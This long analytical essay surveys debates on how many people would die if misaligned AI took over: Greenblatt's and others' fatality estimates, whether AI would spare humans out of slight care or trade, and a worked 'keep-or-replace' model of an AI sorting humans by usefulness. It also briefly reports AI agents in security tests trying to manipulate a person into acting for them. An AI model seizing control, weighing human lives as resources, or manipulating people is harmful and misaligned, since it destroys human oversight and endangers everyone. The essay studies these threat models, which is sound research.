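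Soares accepts that an AI might scan people's brains before killing them and sell the scans to aliens. But he credits any happy result to the aliens' compassion, and he doubts that distant benefactors would spend their money on humans rather than on the many other things they could want. Buyers' preferences are also uncertain. A commenter under Greenblatt's post suggested that some buyers might prefer a frozen copy of humanity to a living population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. On this view, the AI would have to decide before it knew who was out there, and stored scans would appeal to the widest range of buyers. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people regard as nearly as bad as death. He expects most buyers to be motivated by what the humans themselves want.

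### Whether slight care would protect actual people

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for human welfare merely because the idea appears in its training data, and they argue that such a preference would probably do people little good. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they suppose that an AI wants free people to get what they want and devotes a billionth of the universe to this. The AI would still have to interpret "free", "people" and "what they want". It might grant any request, including one to end humanity. It might hold people to the moral outlook of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

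They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. They also argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too, much as nature lovers might redesign nature. An AI could therefore care slightly about something like humans without keeping the existing ones alive and well.

Christiano thinks this standard for kindness is too high. If people tried to help a weaker species and the creatures plainly hated the help, most people would try something else. They could see that the creatures didn't want to die without a theory of what the creatures would want after perfect reflection. This is a good answer to any scheme that its victims would protest, but a weaker one to the case Soares has in mind, in which people accept each step and end up in a situation they would have refused at the start. The exchange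 led Soares to give a little more weight to an AI that keeps existing people and warps them instead of killing them, and he wasn't sure he would put more than 90% on his guess that they would simply end up dead.

Even an AI that cared about people in the right way might have a better use for the resources, and a billionth of its resources could be a whole galaxy. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared this to buying fruit. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

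The objection turns on what "caring slightly" means. Let f be the share of resources that the AI loses by sparing people, and N the number of galaxies in its reach. An AI that is willing to give up a share s for people's sake spares them when:

s > f

An AI that values their survival as much as it values h galaxies spares them when:

h > f × N

If f is one billionth and N is a billion, the latter AI has to value humanity more than a galaxy, and people's chances get worse as the universe gets larger. Greenblatt answered that he meant the former kind of caring. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the humans who happened to be using some of it.

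Another commenter accepted that an AI might give each thing it cares about a share of its resources, but worried about competition for those shares. The AI might care about a nearly endless list of things as much as it cares about people, and the galaxies it would lose by delaying its expansion could matter more to it than sparing them. Calculating how few resources human survival would take can't settle this, because it leaves open how the AI would divide what it has. Humans are the only known minds that divide resources in shares, and they don't do it consistently.

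### When survival stops being cheap

Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%. His first reason is conflict between powerful AI systems. An AI at war would give up more by sparing people, because a delay that hardly matters to AI systems as a group could ruin one side. An AI might also strongly prefer to have things soon, in which case even a month's delay would be a large loss.

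Greenblatt says an AI that cares slightly about people might still not spare them if a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it values. The AI might also never get round to sparing them. People and organisations hardly ever act on a very small priority unrelated to the rest of their work, even if it takes very few resources. An AI in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might be better at this, and Greenblatt considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

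### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, there would be about a 25% chance of extinction and, averaged over many possible takeovers, around 50% of people now living would die. He calls his post low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but he shows his steps, so readers can see which guesses matter.

His definitions affect the result. He leaves out takeovers in which AI systems gain power through deals with humans and largely keep those deals. He counts people as dead if they are altered without their informed consent and become extremely different or would consider the change as bad as dying. He also counts people as dead if they are uploaded and would object even after reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years.

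He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks it perhaps 85% likely that the AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from their own preferences or outside payment, and about 20% likely that a small motive isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. He then raises people's chances of survival a little, because the AI might have a much larger motive or might not want to expand quickly. He guesses separately at deaths from the other two causes.

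| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die; about 30% dead on average |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% dead on average, under the same condition |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, or slightly less after allowing for the condition in the last row, and Greenblatt rounds the total to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die. The overall expected toll is therefore:

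0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

The result depends mostly on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little about people. A commenter on Redwood Research's site put that chance at no more than 10–15%, mostly from the prospect of trade with aliens. With 15% in place of 85%, an AI would have a small but sufficient motive to spare people in only 12% of takeovers. Industrial expansion would then kill most people in nearly nine out of ten takeovers, before any of the later adjustments.

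In a later comment, Greenblatt was somewhat less optimistic. He put the chance that AI systems would care enough to spare people for their own reasons at about 35%. He gave a 75% chance that outside parties would make sparing people worthwhile, if the AI cares about distant trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If those two sources were independent and the conditions held, the chance of at least one would be about 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are correlated, since AI systems are less likely to rescue strangers if humans wouldn't do so either. The combined figure should therefore be lower. He raised the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them, to perhaps 35%, and left extinction at about 25%.

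Greenblatt's low estimate of deaths in the takeover itself draws partly on human coups, which usually kill few people. Commenters objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that rulers of mineral-rich countries need very few of their citizens, and that keeping a coup bloodless is often still the best strategy. One commenter answered that such rulers still have to sell their minerals, and mass murder brings sanctions. Sanctions wouldn't deter an AI that doesn't trade with anyone, which makes the comparison with coups less reassuring.

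Soares replied to the post as So8res. He and Greenblatt agree that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave people, at best, as something like zoo animals. Soares expects any weak preference about humans to become distorted, and he thinks most ways of selling people's backups to aliens involve what most people would call death. They disagree partly about what counts as death, since Greenblatt considers an uploaded person to have survived if she is content with the result on reflection.

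### A reply that reaches 89%

In 2026 another writer answered Greenblatt on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, and arrived at about 89% expected deaths given a takeover. The writer expects either very few deaths or nearly total ones, and gives these chances for the future as a whole:

- 29% that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions;
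- 8% that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people;
- 63% that it kills fewer than 1%.

The 89% follows if a takeover means either of the first two outcomes and the second kills half of humanity on average. Those outcomes have a combined chance of 37%, with expected deaths of 29 + 4 = 33 points, and 33 divided by 37 is 0.89. This leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which Greenblatt's calculation includes. If such takeovers made up 10 of the remaining 63 points, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to about 70%. Part of the gap between the two headline figures therefore comes from what each counts as a takeover, but the underlying views still differ.

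Most of that gap comes from how the writer expects humans to respond. Greenblatt allows for takeovers in which expanding industry kills many people and the AI protects the rest. The writer replies that people who saw the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, so they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. The writer compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

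Resistance is a good reason to expect fewer intermediate outcomes if the AI is only moderately stronger than its opponents, but it matters much less if the AI is overwhelmingly strong. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely. The airliner comparison illustrates the pattern but isn't independent evidence for it, because the forces in a crash are unrelated to an AI's motives.

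The writer also expects a rogue AI to be less rational. Current AI systems that defy people are often confused or openly malicious when they do so. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if this greatly harmed its own interests, so it would not matter to the AI how little it would lose by sparing people.

### Everyone or no one

If a patient AI had already won, nearly all it would lose by sparing people is the time it took to make them safe. That delay would happen once, and each further person would add almost nothing. An AI that had paused its expansion to shelter a billion people would therefore gain very little by leaving the others outside. It would need nobody's skills, so it would have no reason to prefer a surgeon to a newborn baby, and keeping either alive would take about the same small amount of resources. If its motive for sparing people were too weak to justify the delay,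 people would die whatever their skills.

This kind of sparing therefore covers nearly everyone or no one, regardless of how useful each person is. An AI could still keep a small sample if it cared about the species rather than its members, or if a buyer wanted only a few specimens. It might then choose people for variety or good health, but their ability to work would make no difference. Greenblatt does, however, mention one case in which usefulness would matter. An AI might kill fewer people during a takeover to keep human allies for a transitional period.

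## People as workers and trading partners of AI

Every AI system today depends on human labour, so even an AI indifferent to people would have a reason to keep some of them alive. How long people would stay useful depends on how quickly machines could take over that labour, and on whether an AI would gain more by trading with people than by replacing them.

### What AI systems still need people for

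In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, proposed a way to judge whether AI still depends on people. By this standard, AI systems would be self-sufficient if, after everyone suddenly died, they could keep copying themselves indefinitely using the chips, power stations and robots already in place.

To avoid shutting down, AIs would have to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house their chips, and eventually replace both. To increase in number, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Later they would have to find new materials and energy as the old ones ran out, and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms and their own pollution. Knowing how to do all this wouldn't be enough, because if people had always maintained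 the power stations, an AI that understood the work might still lack the robots to do it.

Some of the necessary knowledge is also hard to write down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much this matters. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by reading and by trial and error. Trial and error takes time, though, so her reply applies better to an AI that takes over the work gradually than to one that has just killed the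 engineers who knew how to do it.

Other work is simple but scattered. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and free a jammed machine at a mine in Chile. Lee says robots might do 99% of each job and still need a person on site for the remaining 1%.

An AI also needs people for their legal standing. It can't ordinarily own land, open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name, so it has to act through a person or a company that people run. A few willing signatories could meet this need, which would disappear if the AI no longer had to obey the courts. An AI without a body might also trick people into helping it. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI agents under test had tried to get a real person to act for them, according to SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*.

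### How soon machines could do without people

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited more by their AI or by their bodies. Cotra thinks AI is the bigger limit. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, and better AI could put them to use. Lee thinks robots also lack the touch and fine control of a human hand, and he worries even more about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Six years ago he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them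 has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, agrees with Cotra in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that minds are the main obstacle. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so a machine with a competent controller can do skilled physical work. In his example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it worked around the clock.

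The same figures show why Lee's point about repairs matters. A robot that lasted a year would cost about $3.40 an hour, before power and maintenance. One that wore out in a week would cost almost $180 an hour, and the human would keep the job.

Binder asks how fast industry could grow after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. He uses United States government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how quickly an economy without human workers could reproduce itself if it reinvested its output. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction delays. Today's economy reinvests far less, because there would be no workers to staff the new factories.

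Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, because few robots exist and the machine tools to make them are scarce. During this period, investors would compete for construction workers, and more people might work in factories than do now. Human labour could therefore be especially valuable to an AI, or to its owners, shortly before machines made it unnecessary.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought describe a similar sequence. AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without them, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss a case for an economy that doubles every week. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip the robots and invent tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. People could then stop being useful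 with much less warning than factory statistics would give.

An AI would not need everyone while it waited. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, around 1% of humanity or less. The number may be higher if her guess leaves out those who feed, teach and care for these workers. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. Once an AI needed only a few thousand people, it could get by with a group it had coerced or won over.

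The workers an AI needs might not have to be experts. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. He doubts that a thousand workers would be enough, because the jobs are spread around the world. Under such a system, workers' knowledge would matter less to an AI, while their health, location and willingness to follow instructions would matter more.

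### Whether people would be the best tool for anything

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to have almost no practical value to a superintelligence. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that human help would only slow it down in building a power plant or designing an experiment. In chess, a human with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors working with an AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone.

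They also reject the idea that an AI would keep people for their different points of view. If it wanted varied advice, it could design AI minds that vary more than humans do and use less energy. They think people who expect an AI to find humans useful usually start with an outcome they like and then invent a reason for the AI to want it. An AI would keep people only if they were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences, and for almost any preference they wouldn't be.

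The chess example supports this conclusion for mental tasks in which a human can only overrule a better decision. It is weaker evidence about physical work, where AI still depends on human hands. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people with the best tool an AI could design, but an AI has to choose among the tools it actually has. An electrician is already available, while a better robot might take years to build. That delay gives people some protection during a transition, but little once the AI has built the robots. Cotra describes a stage well beyond bare self-sufficiency at which people would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal, from mining ore to sending something into space.

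People might be useful in ways that don't involve labour, though none of the uses described here requires billions of them. An AI could study people, or keep a few as caretakers to restart its machines after a solar storm. But well-protected spare machines would probably be more reliable, and making caretakers obedient enough to be safe might destroy the inventiveness that made them useful. The AI could also hold people hostage to restrain a government or a rival AI that cared about them, but this would work only while such an opponent remained.

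### Ants and bees

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes the common claim that an AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, thinks people who make this comparison misunderstand why nobody hires ants. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day. They might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 worth of sugar a day, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, which people find much harder.

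Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would give in return. An AI could talk to people. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which would save the AI the effort of killing them. Grace concedes that the comparison fails in another respect, because ants can do things that people can't, while an AI might eventually do everything that people can. People might then have little to offer in trade, even though they could communicate with it.

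A more hopeful parable, about bees, answers Bostrom's story of sparrows who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant before they know how to tame it. In the reply, clever bees in 10,000 BC worry that humans will one day destroy them. Humans could, but the bees overlook pollination, which gives humans a selfish reason to keep them alive. The parable supports a broader argument that species of very unequal power often help, avoid or ignore one another. Greater intelligence would make it easier for an AI to kill people, but also to cooperate with them or keep out of their way, so it need not make killing more likely.

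That argument has two weaknesses. First, people can observe only the species that have survived alongside them, and many of these, such as plankton, rarely compete with people for anything, whereas humans use land and energy that an AI could want. Second, humans protect pollinators partly because they can't yet replace them, but an AI might have a substitute for human work that uses fewer resources.

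The bees' actual situation isn't very reassuring either. Being useful has kept honeybees alive, but as livestock. Beekeepers choose which bees breed, move hives as they please, take the honey and feed the bees syrup instead, and destroy diseased or troublesome colonies. The United States had about 6 million honeybee colonies in 1947 and has since lost 3.5 million. Wild bees get less protection from being useful. Half of the bumblebee species that lived in Oklahoma in 1949 had disappeared from the state by 2013.

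### Whether an AI would rather negotiate than fight

People could also offer an AI peace. Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that an AI whose aims conflicted with human aims would be more likely to negotiate than to fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some settlement. Rational opponents might still fight, mainly because they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises, or want something they can't divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between people and AI. He still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5% if AI transforms the world this century.

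A settlement might not be generous. An indifferent AI would accept a deal only if it gave up no more than it would lose in a fight, including any damage people could do. Early on, it would have to give up a lot to keep everyone alive, because people and AI would be competing for the same planet. Housing everyone at Bangladesh's population density would take roughly 4% of the world's land (about 6 million square kilometres), and farming now uses about a third. Sparing people would become easier as the AI expanded into space, but by then it would probably be much stronger and so lose less in a fight.

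Barnett's case is weakest on whether an AI would keep its promises. If an AI could defeat people more easily every year, it would have more and more reason to break a deal. People might build a device that would destroy something valuable if the AI attacked, but the threat would weaken as the AI spread its machines more widely. A deal also wouldn't have to include everyone. An AI might, for example, make concessions to a government with nuclear weapons and offer nothing to people who posed no threat. Negotiation therefore looks most promising with an AI that still needs human labour or isn't yet sure it would win.

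### Ricardo's example

Economists have a more general argument that the weak can trade profitably with the strong. It rests on comparative advantage. Of two goods, a party has a comparative advantage in the one it can make by giving up less of the other than its trading partner would, even if it is worse at making both. David Ricardo illustrated this in 1817 with England and Portugal. In his example, Portugal needs fewer hours of work than England to make either cloth or wine, and each country wants one unit of each.

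| | England | Portugal | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to make one unit of cloth | 100 | 90 | |
| Hours to make one unit of wine | 120 | 80 | |
| Total hours without trade | 220 | 170 | 390 |
| Total hours if England makes two units of cloth and Portugal two of wine | 200 | 160 | 360 |
| Hours saved | 20 | 10 | 30 |

If they then swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, each country gets what it wanted with less work. Both save work because making a unit of cloth means giving up 100 ÷ 120 = 0.83 units of wine in England but 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125 in Portugal. Both gain if a unit of cloth trades for any amount of wine between those two figures.

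Someone who replaces Portugal with an AI might conclude that people will always have work and will always benefit from it. This conclusion needs three assumptions that may fail:

1. Each party owns itself and can refuse to trade.
2. The stronger party cannot cheaply make more of itself.
3. The weaker party earns enough to live on.

### The freedom to refuse

England can turn down a bad offer because it can still make its own cloth and wine in 220 hours. Suppose Portugal conquers England. The new ruler would still put the English to work on cloth, because this division of labour saves the same 30 hours. But the ruler would decide how much wine they received, and might kill workers who refused, not just withhold their wages. Comparative advantage would still describe the most efficient division of work, but the English might not benefit from it.

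Like a conqueror, an AI that had taken over might keep people working for as long as it benefited, as people have done with animals and slaves, or it might just take their land.

### When the stronger party can copy itself

In Ricardo's example, hours of work are scarce. Portugal leaves the cloth to England because each hour a Portuguese worker spends on cloth is an hour not spent on wine. AI systems may not face this limit, because they can run more copies of themselves when they have more chips and power.

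Suppose Portugal could manufacture workers, food was the scarce resource, and an hour's work took the same amount of food in either country. The food needed for 200 hours of work would yield two units of cloth in England and about 2.2 in Portugal. A Portugal that cared only about output would do better to take England's food than to buy its cloth.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, makes this argument with sunlight. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he is rich. A superintelligence might let the Earth keep its sunlight out of kindness, but to keep it through trade, people would have to use $77 worth of sunlight to make something that the superintelligence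 valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky observes that Ricardo's law doesn't imply that people could do this, and he thinks it would be odd if they could. He makes a similar point about European settlers in the Americas, who wouldn't necessarily have profited more from Native Americans' labour than from their land.

The economics writer Noah Smith gives the best-known argument on the other side in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, written in 2024 and republished in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. But an AI can't use the same computing power for two jobs at once, so doing one job has an opportunity cost, which is the value it could have produced in the other. In his example, a human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour's appointment. An AI could use a certain amount of computing power to produce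 $1,000 as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Because the AI would produce $1,000 less as a doctor than as an engineer, the human sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

Readers often reply that AI will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that more AI would make society richer, which would increase demand for AI's most valuable work and raise the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else. As long as somebody has to choose where to use AI, some work could still go to people.

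His argument depends on AI being limited by something people don't need, such as computing power. It wouldn't hold if the limit were energy or land, which people need too. Smith acknowledges that if anyone could create more AI simply by using more energy, it might make economic sense to let people starve. In his example, it would make sense if the resources that supported the doctor for an hour could instead supply more than a tenth of the AI's computing power. Used for engineering, that tenth would produce $200, as much as the doctor does.

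Smith thinks the real economy is some way from this point. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, but energy prices haven't changed much, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of chips. He also expects governments to restrict data centres or tax their owners before people starve. Neither protection is permanent, because Binder's automated economy would build its own chip factories, and a government could do little about an AI that had already taken over.

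### Work that doesn't pay enough to live on

In Ricardo's example, trade alone can't starve England, because England could support itself before it began to trade. Most people today couldn't support themselves without trade, because they own little or no farmland and have to buy their food with wages or with money from someone else. Comparative advantage may help them choose which work to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, although each of them has a comparative advantage in something.

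If an AI can do a job for $1 an hour, an employer who cares only about output won't pay a person more than that for the same work. Someone who needs $2 an hour to live could then find work and still starve.

A simple economic model shows how a large supply of AI workers could push wages down. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, describes a version by Barnett in which AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour. The model treats each new AI worker as an addition to the workforce. In the standard form of such a model, output is:

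Y = A × Kᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ

Here K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is the total labour of people and AI, and A is the level of technology. The exponent a measures how much output depends on capital. A competitive employer pays a worker what one more unit of labour adds to output:

w = (1 − a) × A × (K ÷ L)ᵃ

If a is one third, a common textbook value, and AI multiplies the workforce by eight while everything else stays the same, wages fall to half their old level. If AI multiplies it by a thousand, they fall to a tenth. Investors would respond by building more machines and factories, and wages would recover fully if capital grew as much as labour. This could take a long time, and wages might never fully recover if good land for factories ran out.

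Better technology could also raise wages. In the first case, doubling A would restore them. Barnett himself says that AI might speed up innovation enough to more than make up for its effect on wages, though he also thinks human work could end up worth less than it costs to keep a person alive.

Wages might fall even with fast growth if AI labour remained a perfect substitute for human labour. Firms would gain by adding AI workers as long as each one cost less than a person's wage, and this would push the wage down to the cost of the AI. People could live on that wage only if running an AI worker cost at least as much as supporting a person, or if falling prices made supporting a person much cheaper.

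### Why people might fare better than horses

People often cite horses as a warning of what can happen to workers whose labour no longer pays for their keep. The United States had about 20 million horses in the 1910s, when engines were beginning to replace them. By 1959 it had about 4.5 million, and the number has since risen to about 6.65 million. The horse population has fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890, and by about 90% in Europe.

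A horse always has a comparative advantage in something too, but this didn't protect the working horse. Stables took up valuable city land and looking after horses took human time, and people found more profitable uses for both. Smith says food wasn't the main problem, because it became cheaper. The horses owned nothing and couldn't refuse their owners' decisions. Owners didn't always slaughter them. Four decades is longer than most horses live, so owners could have achieved much of the decline by breeding fewer. Americans now keep horses mainly because they enjoy riding them.

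Tabarrok expects people to do better than horses did, partly because people differ more from AI than horses did from engines. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes only if one can replace the same number of the other in every task. An engine was about a hundred times better than a horse at nearly everything a horse did. An AI might do the work of a thousand software engineers but only two economists, and people could then specialise where its lead was smallest. Tabarrok notes that even workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes.

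This difference would make each person more productive as AI systems multiplied, but it wouldn't guarantee higher pay. Tabarrok concedes that AI could make whatever people produce so abundant that its price fell faster than their output rose. Something like this happened to horses when engines made food and transport cheap.

He also points out that horses couldn't use the technology that replaced them. Farmers still earn a good living although food is cheap, because they can drive tractors. People may likewise use AI to become more productive or invent new kinds of work. Despite decades of automation, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974 after inflation, according to Noahpinion. But an AI that can do every part of a job may not need anyone to direct it, whereas a tractor needs a driver.

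Tabarrok's other main reason is that humans own the AI and will spend part of what they earn from it on things that people make. They might want handmade goods, human waiters or human nurses even when machines are cheaper. This demand could keep wages up for people who provide such things, even if machines could do the work better. But it depends on who has the money, since a misaligned AI that had seized the owners' wealth might not want human goods or services.

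Tabarrok is most worried about fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence. They could replace many workers without producing enough growth or new technology to raise the pay of the rest. He considers this unlikely, and Lee's doubts about robots suggest it is at least some way off. As long as machines remain clumsy or expensive to repair, even an AI that could outthink everyone would have a practical reason to keep some people alive and fit for work.

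## How a selection of people by usefulness would work

An AI's need for workers is a reason to spare those workers, but not anyone else. The claim that an AI with power over people would therefore sort them can go by the name of the sorting hypothesis. It has five premises:

1. The AI needs some human work.
2. People differ in what they can offer.
3. The AI can tell them apart.
4. Keeping the others costs the AI more than they are worth to it.
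5. The AI does not care about the others for their own sake.

All five take for granted that the AI already has the power to decide who lives.

### Whether the premises hold together

The first premise is true today. In his book on AI, Gregory Stock goes further and argues that an AI would have no need to get rid of humanity because people are so useful to it, according to Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* But an AI that depends on the crews of power stations can't easily start killing people, because the crews could switch it off. By the time it can ignore everyone's wishes, it may have robots and no longer need the crews. Selection by usefulness therefore requires an AI that is strong enough to decide who lives but still needs human workers.

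*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) describes something like this stage. Turchin wrote it for future AI systems, hoping that one will read it and decide to spare people. His "Young AI" has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, and he thinks an early AI might use people as factory workers. The stage would be long if AI gained political and military power well before it had good robots, but it might hardly exist if both arrived together.

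A person's usefulness to an AI would depend on what they can do and on how many others can do the same work. If an AI needs a million electricians and there are two million, it can lose any one of them, however skilled, and still have enough. Usefulness would also depend on how the AI uses people. If it directed their every movement, it would have little reason to select them by skill.

To judge who is useful, an AI could start with the records that employers, schools and hospitals already keep. Some AI systems already rank people. But records describe what people did in the old economy, and a technician who knows which setting keeps a particular machine running may have the same record as colleagues who don't. People would also have reason to exaggerate their skills and to hide any knowledge that would let a machine replace them.

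The fourth premise holds only if the people the AI doesn't find useful are in its way, either because it wants their land and energy or because it fears them. Someone who grows her own food on land that the AI doesn't want takes nothing from it. Turchin suggests that once an AI no longer needs its workers, killing them might take more effort than their atoms are worth, so it would leave them alone as a kind of garbage. He also quotes a Reddit user who thought an AI might keep some people as working animals and leave others "wild". People are most likely to be in the way early on, while the AI is still confined to the Earth. That is also when it is most likely to need workers, so the first and fourth premises can at least be true at the same time.

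The fifth premise is the weakest, since an AI that cared even slightly about people might spare them all. It could also care about only some people, such as those who share its opinions, but then it would be sparing them because it favoured them, not because they were useful.

### The keep-or-replace rule

If all five premises hold, a simple rule describes what the AI does. Let R be the yearly cost of having machines do a person's work, and let U be her yearly upkeep cost. The AI keeps her for use as long as:

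R > U

If it would also spend an amount W each year on her life for its own sake, it keeps her as long as:

R + W > U

The economist Pascual Restrepo gives a theory of R in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He supposes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. A worker is then worth the computing power that she saves. If machines already do some of the same work, her wage equals the cost of the computing needed to replace her. If they don't, her wage is lower, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate the job. Restrepo points out that some work may stay with humans only because so many people are available to do it that their labour is cheap. His model leaves out what people cost to keep, so it covers only one side of the rule.

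Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI controls 1,000 people, each with an upkeep of 20 units a year. Replacing them with machines would require 500 units a year for each of the first 50 people, 100 for each of the next 200, 30 for each of the next 450, and nothing for the remaining 300, whose work the AI doesn't need. The amounts for machines halve every year.

| Year | Cost of replacing each of the 50 | Each of the 200 | Each of the 450 | People worth keeping for use |
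|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 30 | 700 |
| 1 | 250 | 50 | 15 | 250 |
| 2 | 125 | 25 | 7.5 | 250 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 50 |
| 4 | 31.3 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 50 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the AI values each life at more than 20 units a year for its own sake, it keeps all 1,000 people permanently. If it values each life at 10 units a year, a person's usefulness only has to cover the other 10 units of upkeep. Because machine costs halve every year, the AI then keeps each useful group just one year longer, and it still removes the 300 at the start.

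The result also depends on how well the AI can tell people apart. If it couldn't do so at all, it would have to use the average replacement cost. It would keep everyone in year 0, when the average is 58.5 units, well above 20, and in year 1, when it is about 29. It would keep no one in year 2, when the average falls below 15. Sorting therefore happens only if the AI has information about individuals. With partial knowledge, it would lean towards keeping people, because keeping a useless person wastes 20 units while losing one of the 50 wastes 480. In year 0, anyone with more than a 4% chance of being one of the 50 would be worth keeping.

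### How long usefulness would last

If upkeep stays the same and machine costs halve every H years, a person remains worth keeping for:

H × log₂(R ÷ U) years

In the illustration this comes to about 4.6 years for the most valuable group, 2.3 years for the second and seven months for the third, the 450. Someone who doubles her value to the AI gains only one more halving period. A person who retrained and moved from the third group to the second would gain about 21 months.

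The illustration uses very fast progress. If machine costs halved every ten years, the 50 would stay useful for 46 years, about as long as a working life. If upkeep fell as fast as machine costs, perhaps because machines also made food and housing cheaper, the original 700 would always be worth keeping, because people stop being useful only when machines become cheap relative to them.

Restrepo's model gives the best reason to doubt that people will stop being useful. He assumes that the computing power needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. People's work would then always have some value, no matter how much computing power the economy had, and he finds that average wages would be higher than before AI. If that value stayed above the cost of people's upkeep, an AI could have a reason to keep some of them indefinitely.

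But the reason would become extremely weak. Restrepo cites estimates that computing could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁸ at most. At those rates, the brains of eight billion people would add less than one part in 10²⁶ to the total, so even a slight concern about rebellion could outweigh their usefulness. Keeping people might also mean giving up more computing power, because the AI could use their land and energy for computing instead.

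Restrepo expects machines eventually to do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, moving goods and keeping order. Any work left to people could include arts, crafts and hospitality, but an AI that had taken over might have no use for these.

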